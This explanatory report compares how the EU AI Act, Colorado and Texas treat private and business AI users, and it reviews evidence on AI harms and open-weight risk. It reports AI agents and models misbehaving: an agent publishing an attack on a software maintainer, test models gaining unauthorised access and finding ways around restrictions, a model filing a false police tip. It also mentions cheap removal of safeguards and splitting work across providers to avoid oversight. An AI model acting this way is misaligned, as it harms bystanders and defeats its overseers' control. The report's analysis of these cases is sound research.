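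The open-source exclusion does not cover a free "nudifier", an app that undresses people in photographs. The European Union's new ban covers systems made for this purpose and systems that readily produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. But the ban on supplying them applies only to placing a system on the market or putting it into service, and a hobbyist may be doing neither. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a handbook on EU product law, treats occasional supplies by hobbyists and charities as outside a business context in principle. Putting a system into service for others means supplying it to a deployer, and private downloaders are not deployers. A court might well reject this defence, particularly from someone who publishes such tools regularly, but the text leaves room for it.

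Open-source providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have a separate, narrower exemption. They do not have to produce some of the technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy, and models that pose a "systemic risk" do not qualify.

People who modify someone else's AI can take on a provider's duties. Article 25, as the Commission sets it out, applies to any "distributor, importer, deployer or other third-party" who does one of three things:

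- puts their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A person who republishes a general chatbot as a tool for choosing between job applicants changes its intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, which is the third case in Article 25 of the EU AI Act. Article 25 does not mention payment, though the person could still argue that a free, one-off release is not commercial.

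For general-purpose models, separate Commission guidelines from 2025 use the amount of computation as an indicative test. A person who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴. A good home graphics card, at an assumed 10¹⁴ operations a second, performs about 2.6 × 10²⁰ in a month, which is nearly 4,000 times less than the threshold. Hobbyists will therefore almost never meet this test, however much they change a model's behaviour. For example, removing a model's safety training takes far less computation than the original training.

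### Colorado ties duties to doing business

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before most of it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's new AI law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the duty to carry out impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Older laws still prohibit discrimination, whether or not a computer is involved.

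The restriction to business survived. The Colorado General Assembly defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado" that deploys a covered system, meaning one that materially influences one of the decisions the law covers, such as who gets a job or a home. The deployer must:

- give people clear notice that it uses such a system;
- explain the system's role within 30 days if the decision goes against them;
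- let them correct inaccurate personal data;
- offer a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable";
- keep records for at least three years.

The law treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice, which under Colorado law is something a person does "in the course of the person's business, vocation, or occupation". This also ties the law to business, although "vocation" may cover a little more than company activity.

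Many businesses are exempt too. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy campaign group EPIC, points out that the exemptions cover many of the industries most likely to use automated decisions, and that individuals cannot sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties and consumer rights, and until 2030 he must usually give a first-time violator 60 days to fix the problem. For this work, the General Assembly assumed an extra 0.4 of a full-time post and set aside $46,190 for the first fiscal year. With so little extra staff, his office will struggle to supervise the state's banks and employers, and would find it even harder to supervise households.

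### Texas has no business test

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA, has applied since 1 January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* defines a deployer as "a person who deploys an artificial intelligence system for use in this state". The legislature's text of the bill as introduced had the narrower phrase "a person doing business in this state", but the final version dropped it. The Act applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that residents use, or develops or deploys AI there.

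It is less clear whether a private user "deploys" a chatbot by typing into it. The introduced bill defined "deploy" as "to put into effect or commercialize", and "put into effect" could describe almost any use. The final Act's definitions omit the verb. They do include the word "household", but to describe the consumers the Act protects rather than users it exempts.

Texas can use a broad definition because TRAIGA places few duties on the people it covers. Apart from disclosure rules for government agencies and health care providers, it mainly prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to cause harm, such as by encouraging suicide, violence or crime, or by discriminating unlawfully. People acting at home don't need an exemption from such a rule. Penalties range from $10,000 for a correctable violation to $200,000 for one that can't be corrected, with more for each day a violation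 continues.

The Act also protects a defendant if "another person" misuses the system. If a private user turns a company's chatbot to a prohibited purpose, the company can therefore blame the user, whom Colorado's law would not cover. Texas's law thus applies to individuals more broadly than Colorado's, although Texas is usually considered the more lenient state. But intent is hard to prove, and the attorney general needs a complaint or some other lead to begin.

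### Five cases

The table shows who would probably count as a deployer under each law. For several entries, no court has decided the question, and one could reach the opposite answer.

| Case | EU AI Act | Colorado | Texas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freelancer | Yes | Yes, if the AI influences a covered decision | Yes |
| Hobbyist with paid subscribers | Yes, if the income is regular | No, unless the hobby involves covered decisions | Probably |
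| Volunteer for a charity | Usually the charity | The charity, if it is doing business and makes covered decisions | The charity, the volunteer or both |
| Landlord with one tenant | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Parent monitoring a child | No | No | Arguable |

Freelancers are the easiest case because the European Commission names them among the people who have to comply. But a company remains the deployer when contractors operate a system on its behalf and under its control. So when a freelance recruiter sifts applications in her client's software, the client has the duties, but she has them if she runs her own tool and sells the shortlist. A freelance illustrator has no duties in Colorado because his drawings don't affect anyone's job or housing.

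Suppose 20 people each pay a hobbyist €3 a month for his AI-made comic videos. The income is small but regular, so on the Commission's reading the videos are professional and he has to disclose any deepfakes in them. (The Act allows a less intrusive disclosure for obvious satire.) The FAA relied on money in a similar way against DiCiurcio, the Philadelphia drone pilot. A video maker with a million viewers and no income has a better claim to be a private user, which is hard to defend on grounds of risk. *Lindqvist* would help a regulator challenge that claim, since the Court did not accept that publishing to the whole internet was a personal activity.

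The volunteer's status depends on who controls the use. If a charity gives her a tool for ranking applications for hardship grants, the charity is the deployer, because the EU definition covers any body, whether or not it makes a profit. If she instead pastes the applications into her own chatbot account without telling anyone, the charity may have had no authority over the use, and she may be the deployer herself, because the work is hardly personal even though it is unpaid. The FAA's purpose test treats unpaid work for a charity in much the same way. In Colorado, the first question would be whether a charity is "doing business", a term the new law does not define.

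A landlord renting out her late mother's flat asks an AI tool to score three applicants. Rent is a regular economic benefit, so she is a deployer under EU law. Whether she will have high-risk duties depends on what the tool assesses. Assessing creditworthiness is on the Commission's list of high-risk uses, but predicting which applicant will keep the flat tidy probably is not.

Colorado's law covers "the lease or purchase of residential real estate" and sets no minimum number of properties, so it could apply to a landlord who uses an AI tool to screen applicants for a single flat. If letting one flat counts as doing business, she must notify applicants beforehand, send an explanation to those the tool helped her reject, and keep the records for three years. Using an ordinary chatbot might not exempt her, because the law excludes only chatbots that nobody intends for such decisions and whose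 terms of use forbid them, and she does intend to use hers that way. In Texas, she breaks the law only if she means to discriminate, and showing that the tool rejected more disabled applicants is not enough to prove intent.

An applicant who loses a flat because of a faulty score is equally badly off whether the landlord owns one property or a thousand. A large landlord repeats the error across many applicants, which is a reason to inspect large landlords first, but a weaker reason to deny an explanation to someone whose landlord owns only one flat.

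The parent is the clearest private user of the five. Suppose a father uses an app that infers his 14-year-old daughter's mood from her voice. He has no duties under the EU or Colorado laws, and even if his use counts as deployment in Texas, none of the state's bans applies to a worried parent. His daughter still has some protection in Europe. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an emotion recognition system remains high-risk even when it is meant only for private use, so the company that sells the app will have to meet the Act's requirements. If the father builds the app himself from an open-weight model, there is no seller to meet them. He can use the app on his daughter, but her teachers generally could not, because the EU bans emotion recognition in schools except for medical or safety reasons.

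## Which AI harms come from businesses and which from private users?

Organisations have caused the best-documented harms from automated decisions, and individuals probably make most sexual deepfakes. No count of AI harms covers both groups, and often nobody knows who was using the system.

### Automated decisions

When an organisation automates a decision, a fault in the system can affect everyone it assesses. iTutorGroup hired Americans to teach English online to students in China. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged in a lawsuit that the company set its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. It said the software turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. One of them discovered the rule by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000.

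Michigan's unemployment agency harmed far more people. Between 2013 and 2015 it used a computer system, MiDAS, to accuse people of benefit fraud, often without staff checking the accusation. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automated findings and concluded that 93% of them, nearly 21,000, were wrong. This count is unusually good because the agency went back through its own files.

Both systems were crude. The tutoring company's software applied an age limit and MiDAS followed rules written by people, so the EU's definition of AI might not cover either. They are still a fair guide to how harm spreads when an organisation relies on automated decisions, because a more sophisticated system would repeat its mistakes in the same way.

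Insurance cases are harder to count. A 2023 lawsuit accuses the American health insurer UnitedHealth of using a prediction tool to end payments for elderly patients' care early. According to the complaint, more than 90% of appeals succeeded, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. Even if both figures are right, the patients who appealed probably included many with strong cases, so the success rate may not hold for the rest.

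Investigation can also clear a company. In 2019 a software developer wrote on Twitter that Apple's credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, and other customers described similar experiences. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The regulator could investigate because the bank that issued the card had kept records. A private person who uses a scoring tool to decide whether to lend to a relative probably keeps no records that a regulator could examine.

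### Chatbots that harm their users

A person who confides in a chatbot is a private user, and may also be the victim if the conversation goes badly. These harms are better counted as the company's, even though they occur in private use, because the company designs the chatbot, runs it and can change it. If the law places duties on the company, exempting the user from a deployer's duties does little to weaken regulation of these harms.

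Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. They looked for conversations in which an American user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage the user. They found two matching entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025.

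Of the 12 entries, six concern individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three describe tests in which researchers drew harmful answers from a chatbot. The other three are composite reports about many users at once, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the entries represented two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of that increase must come from the composite reports, so the estimate depends heavily on how one interprets those three.

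Companies can measure some of this directly. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was roughly 1.2 million people a week. The estimate covers people at risk, many of whom may have received sensible answers. News stories could not have provided this figure, but nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.

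Gradual harm is the hardest kind to count. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 reported incidents involving children and warns that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event to report. All the reports come through journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms rather than directly from children.

### Sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery

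The strongest evidence of widespread harm by individuals concerns sexual images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, most of them on the sharing site Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. The researchers examined more than 2,000 of the models in detail, and 96% targeted women. The targets ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers.

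These numbers do not measure how many people were harmed. Several models may depict the same celebrity, one person may download hundreds of them, and some downloaders may never make a sexual image. But a single downloaded model can produce any number of images. Hawkins and colleagues found signs in the models' descriptions that many publishers intended sexual use, and they consider their results a fraction of the full picture. Because they studied models, they cannot say how many publishers and downloaders were amateurs. The sharing site is full of free models, which suggests that most were amateurs, but the site itself is a business.

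The main source of data on child abuse imagery is the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a total of 4,586 realistic AI-generated still images for 2025, or 1% of all the abuse images the charity recorded that year. The charity found 6,310 in the first half of 2026 (Pandey 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). That is roughly 40% more than in all of 2025, and the monthly rate was more than two and a half times as high.

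But 2025 was a low year for still images. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts 8,029 AI images and videos in 2025, up 14% on the year before, which implies about 7,040 in 2024. The 2024 total was almost all still images, since IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports only 13 AI videos that year, compared with 3,440 in 2025.

| Realistic AI material found by the IWF | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
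| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Still images | about 7,030 (implied) | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,440 | not in the latest figures |

The number of still images therefore seems to have fallen by about a third in 2025 before rising sharply. The monthly rate in early 2026 was about 1.8 times the 2024 rate. The move to video is more striking than either comparison, and a count of still images alone doesn't show it.

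The IWF counts only material that its analysts have seen and judged illegal, so its totals depend partly on where they look and exclude images that someone makes at home and never shares. The charity also cautions that its figures do not represent individual children, because some children appear repeatedly, sometimes in large sets made by one creator. The totals are a minimum for what exists online, but they are more reliable than most figures on AI misuse because trained analysts have checked each image.

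They do not show who made the images. Many of the makers are probably individuals acting for themselves, but the IWF also found subscription sites that let customers generate abuse imagery from a choice of child models, some of which resembled known victims. These sites are criminal businesses serving private users.

Reports from child victims include some private harm that analysts would not find on public websites. In the first half of 2026, Report Remove, a service for young people in the UK run by the IWF and the helpline Childline, received 420 reports of sexual images that the child believed someone had faked or altered. It received 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). The children may not know whether the person used AI or ordinary editing software, and the increase may partly reflect more children knowing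 about the service.

### Fraud and cybercrime

Criminals who use AI rarely resemble either a business or a hobbyist. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which everyone else, including the firm's finance chief, was a deepfake. The loss is well established because the firm knew what it had paid, but early reports did not identify the fraudsters, who might have been two people with a laptop or a large gang.

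Cybercrime on hosted models is easier to trace. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Anthropic could reconstruct the attack because the work had passed through its computers, and it then banned the accounts.

Such disclosures are a poor basis for comparing years or companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, points out that the number of cases a company reports depends on how much it invests in detection. A company that doubles its investigations team may report more crime even if its customers commit less. The figures also exclude criminals who run a model at home.

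The private-use exemption matters less for fraudsters than for hobbyists. The European Commission does not extend it to criminal activity, and fraud is a crime whatever tool is used. The difficulty is finding the fraudster, as it was for FAA inspectors trying to find the operator of an unregistered drone.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

An AI agent can act on websites for days while its owner does something else, so a hobbyist can cause harm without intending to. A case from February 2026 may be the first well-documented example.

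Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts that an account called "crabby-rathbun" proposed a small improvement to the code. Shambaugh judged that an AI had written it and closed the request because the project required human contributors. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had published. The post, about 1,100 words long, accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". Shambaugh disputed some of its claims.

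The post clearly appeared, because it was public and several people wrote about it at the time. It is less certain that an agent wrote it unprompted. The operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh weighs this account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), his blog post copied in the AI Incident Database. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted alone, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

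Shambaugh leans towards the first explanation for three reasons. The code, the attack and a later apology all came within a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity. The agent produced its long, error-filled posts faster than a person could have done the research, and the operator's own writing looked quite different from those posts. But the operator could have sent instructions at any point in those 59 hours, and Shambaugh's only record was the agent's public activity.

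The operator's instructions, if genuine, were careless but not malicious. The agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to be unpleasant to people, along with the line "Don't stand down". When the agent mentioned replies to its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. After the attack, the operator advised it to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days.

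It is reasonable to call the operator a hobbyist, but nobody has confirmed who the operator is. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to help scientific software, which sounds like private use. Within two hours of the story spreading, somebody launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent. Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists, but the launch still gave someone a way to profit.

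The operator says that the agent switched between models from several companies, so that no single company saw everything it was doing. Each would have seen only fragments, most of them ordinary programming. A hobbyist can thus escape much of a company's oversight without downloading a model.

The direct harm was mainly to one man's reputation, which is much less than the harm from 21,000 false accusations of fraud. Shambaugh worries more that personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace. Professional journalists also harmed him. The news site Ars Technica retracted its article about the incident because it reportedly presented AI-generated text as direct quotations from him.

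### What a biology trial found about severe misuse

Past incidents reveal little about rare disasters, such as someone using AI to make a dangerous virus. Experiments can test part of that threat. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked in a real laboratory on tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease.

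The researchers randomly assigned 77 volunteers to use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the classifiers that companies normally use to block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the volunteers how to do the tasks, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The difference was not statistically significant. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible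 range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

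Whether stronger models would help more depends on why AI helped so little. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and better models are likely to make fewer of these mistakes. The volunteers also struggled to get useful answers, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. A model that knows more biology will not necessarily teach someone to handle cells, but one that can watch them through a camera and correct their mistakes might.

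Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so a policy that still relies on the 5.2% figure lacks up-to-date evidence. Hong and colleagues say that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The trial was easier than a real attempt in that the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, but harder in that they could not study at home or ask anyone for help.

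Trained biologists who act alone may also be a greater worry than novices. They are private individuals too, and they are better able to spot wrong answers and ask sharper questions. The trial did not test anyone like them.

### Governments and developers

State influence campaigns come from neither businesses nor private users. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026) describes two that OpenAI found among its users. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. They also ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

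The count of articles is fairly reliable, but nobody knows how many readers believed them. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention. The operators were doing a job, so they were not private users, but a law requiring commercial deployers to disclose their use of AI would hardly have made them tell readers. OpenAI stopped them by closing their accounts.

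Developers can also cause harm before anyone else uses the system. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that several Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The company acknowledged that the models' actions were misaligned, or contrary to what their developer wanted, but said that the models were only trying to solve the exercises and sometimes tried to stop.

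*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes further cases. During tests and internal work, Anthropic's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model met a restriction and found a way around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

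In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little police time, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". No customer had asked for the tip and no hobbyist was involved, so a law that only sorted AI users into businesses and private individuals would overlook the company that caused the problem.

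### How incident databases record the user

Researchers comparing harms from businesses and individuals usually begin with incident databases, but these rarely record which kind of user was involved. The AI Incident Database lists the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and those harmed. Its entry on the Shambaugh case, *Incident 1373* (2026), lists the deployers as "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun" and MJ Rathbun, the agent itself, so a researcher cannot tell from the list whether to count the case as private use. The summary still describes the operator as unidentified, although the attached reports include the operator's anonymous account.

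"Deployer" also has a looser meaning in the database than in law. In January 2025, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) listed Tesla as the most frequent deployer, with 39 incidents, followed by Facebook with 36, Google with 28 and "unknown" with 23. Someone who uses Tesla's driver-assistance system on a trip to the shops is a private user, but the database lists Tesla as the deployer.

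Ranking deployers by name also obscures harm spread across many individuals. If 1,000 men each made one deepfake, each would have one incident and rank far below Tesla, which leads the list with only 39. The ranking is useful for finding companies with repeated problems, but it would look much the same whether individuals caused a tenth of all harm or most of it.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and what companies disclose to investors, links each incident to the system's provider as well as its deployer. A scam that a private user writes with a company's chatbot can therefore count toward the company's total. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the study's sample of US-registered firms except Alphabet, Google's parent. Some of OpenAI's total must reflect ChatGPT's popularity.

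Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) come closest to answering this question directly in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They read reports of 499 incidents from two databases and recorded what went wrong and who was harmed. Most incidents arose from how people used the system, and most harmed somebody other than the user. Malicious use was common. An earlier study they cite, by Velázquez and colleagues, covered 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found that the great majority harmed the person dealing with the system.

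This suggests that generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, has shifted harm towards bystanders. That would strengthen the case for regulating private use. But a "user" in these studies can be either an employee or a teenager at home. Li and colleagues also had to guess at some outcomes. In one report, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down. The researchers could not tell whether this was the wrong decision, so they assumed the worst when classifying it.

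### Why press reports cannot give rates

An incident reaches a press-based database only if someone notices the harm, a journalist writes about it and somebody submits the story. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that only a very small fraction of incidents in the media reach the AI Incident Database, almost all of them through reports in English. Surprising or controversial stories are the most likely to be included. An incident involving a famous company is more newsworthy than one involving an unknown person, though an unknown person's bizarre use of an AI agent may be more newsworthy still.

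Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count mixes three things together:

reported incidents = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Reports involving chatbots and self-harm rose sixfold, from two to 12. If three times as many people had such conversations in 2025 and the share of harms reported stayed the same, the chatbots became twice as harmful per conversation. If journalists also became twice as likely to cover a case, the chatbots did not become more harmful. The count of 12 is consistent with both explanations, and it is so small that chance could explain some of the rise.

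Comparing businesses with private users is harder still, because all three factors probably differ between them. The numbers in the next table are invented.

| | Businesses | Private users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents in the database | 300 | 100 |
| Share of harms reported | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Actual harms | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| Number of uses | 30 million | 10 billion |
| Harms per million uses | 100 | 10 |

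In this example, private users cause 33 times as many harms as businesses, although each business use is ten times as likely to cause one. A reader of the database would instead conclude that businesses cause three times as much harm as private users. The first row alone is not enough to work out either of the other results.

Reporting habits also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes two opposing effects on how many incidents reach the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI grows along with its use, which brings in more reports. But as AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering ordinary failures. Nobody knows which effect is stronger in a given year.

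Mengesha and colleagues propose following the trend for one narrowly defined harm instead of comparing totals. An analyst estimates how much exposure and harm have each changed between two periods, then works out whether harm per use is rising or falling. A steady bias distorts the trend less than it distorts totals, because it affects both periods. If the plausible range for either quantity spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no answer. That will often be the right choice for private use of downloaded models, because nobody can count the uses.

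Mandatory reporting will reveal more about harms from businesses than about harms from individuals. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents from the providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and from the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. California's law and, from 2027, New York's apply only to a handful of leading developers. None of these laws requires private users to report. Official AI statistics based on these rules would make businesses look worse simply because they had to report. The FAA's accident reports already have this bias.

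## How much do open-weight models add to the risk from private use?

When criminals misuse a hosted model, the company that runs it has records of what they did. Anthropic used such records to trace the theft of data from at least 17 organisations. If the thief had run an open-weight model on his own machine, there would have been no company logs to read and no account to close. The EU's private-use exclusion treats hosted and downloaded models alike, even though a provider can monitor use only when it hosts the model.

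### What changes after a download

A company that hosts a model can monitor requests and close accounts even if the law exempts the user. It can also fix a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model.

A developer loses these powers once someone downloads the model. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for hacking and biological weapons risks, but downloaded models have no such filters and nobody can revoke access to them. A developer can delete the files from its web page, but not from the computers of people who already have copies. If someone later finds a serious fault, the developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who has the faulty one can keep it.

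Most developers also train their models to refuse certain requests. A downloaded model keeps this training, but anyone who has the parameters can change them. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) write in *Open-Access AI* that a dedicated person can remove such guardrails for less than $200. They mention "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama model without its original safeguards. Once one person posts a modified model, thousands of others can download it without having the skill or spending the money to make it themselves.

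Some open-weight models need little alteration before they can be misused. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so an independent comparison would be better.

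Supervision of hosted models has gaps too. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer, claimed to have switched between several companies' models so that no single company saw the whole project. Many people also use open-weight models without downloading them, through companies that host them. Those companies could monitor their customers as closely as a developer does, but they have less at stake if someone else's model misbehaves.

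### How far behind are open-weight models?

The most capable models are closed, so people who rely on downloads have to wait for an open-weight model with the same abilities. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this wait by counting the days back from when a model's weights became public to when a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The index puts models of different ages on a common scale.

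On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. This lag grows until a better open-weight model appears, so by that date it was 93 days. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Other researchers have measured the gap differently. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses its own index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. The UK's AI Security Institute looks only at hacking, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

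| Measure | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo (the leading US open-weight model) | General ability | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
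| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a longer gap, of six to ten months, through most of 2025, so open-weight models have been catching up at hacking. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, adds that the result rests on 70 tests of narrow skills and that the gap is somewhat longer for extended attacks on simulated networks.

The measured lag of open models depends a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, which would make the model look better than it is. All these figures compare models that the public can use. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

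A general score can also hide a large gap in one dangerous skill. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro is based, was only 95 days behind at its release. But the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found it far behind at hacking. In one of two tests described in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they gave the model 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code, while the leading closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 on average.

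The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no one defending it and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result is evidence about small, badly protected systems.

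### What a few months' delay means

A dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will probably reach private machines in two stages:

date on private machines = date in a closed model + open-weight lag + time until affordable hardware can run it

Events in 2026 illustrate the lag. In the spring Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues describe as the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Their head start lasted less than five months, until Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

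Whether that is long enough depends on how fast defenders work. Users are protected from a flaw only after somebody writes a fix and they install it. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it on machines that have not been updated. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, which many private individuals could afford. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* relays AISI's warning that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

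Even if open-weight models stay the same number of months behind closed ones, the gap in ability can grow or shrink with the speed of progress. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reports corresponds to eight points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If closed models improve faster, each month of delay keeps more ability off private machines, but the models that arrive after the delay are also a bigger improvement over the ones already there.

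### Can a home computer run them?

The main obstacle to running a large model at home is memory, because the machine needs to hold all the parameters:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Moonshot says Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the three-trillion-parameter class. Its parameters would take up about 1.5 terabytes if compressed to four bits each, which is common. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so a hobbyist would need 47 of them. Eight data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes each could hold the parameters, but with almost no memory left for running the model, and such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars. A machine with a lot of ordinary memory would be cheaper but much slower.

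At the other end, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, has 21 billion parameters and runs in about 16 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers and better laptops have. So private individuals can easily run a small model at home, but very few can run the one that leads Raschka's comparison.
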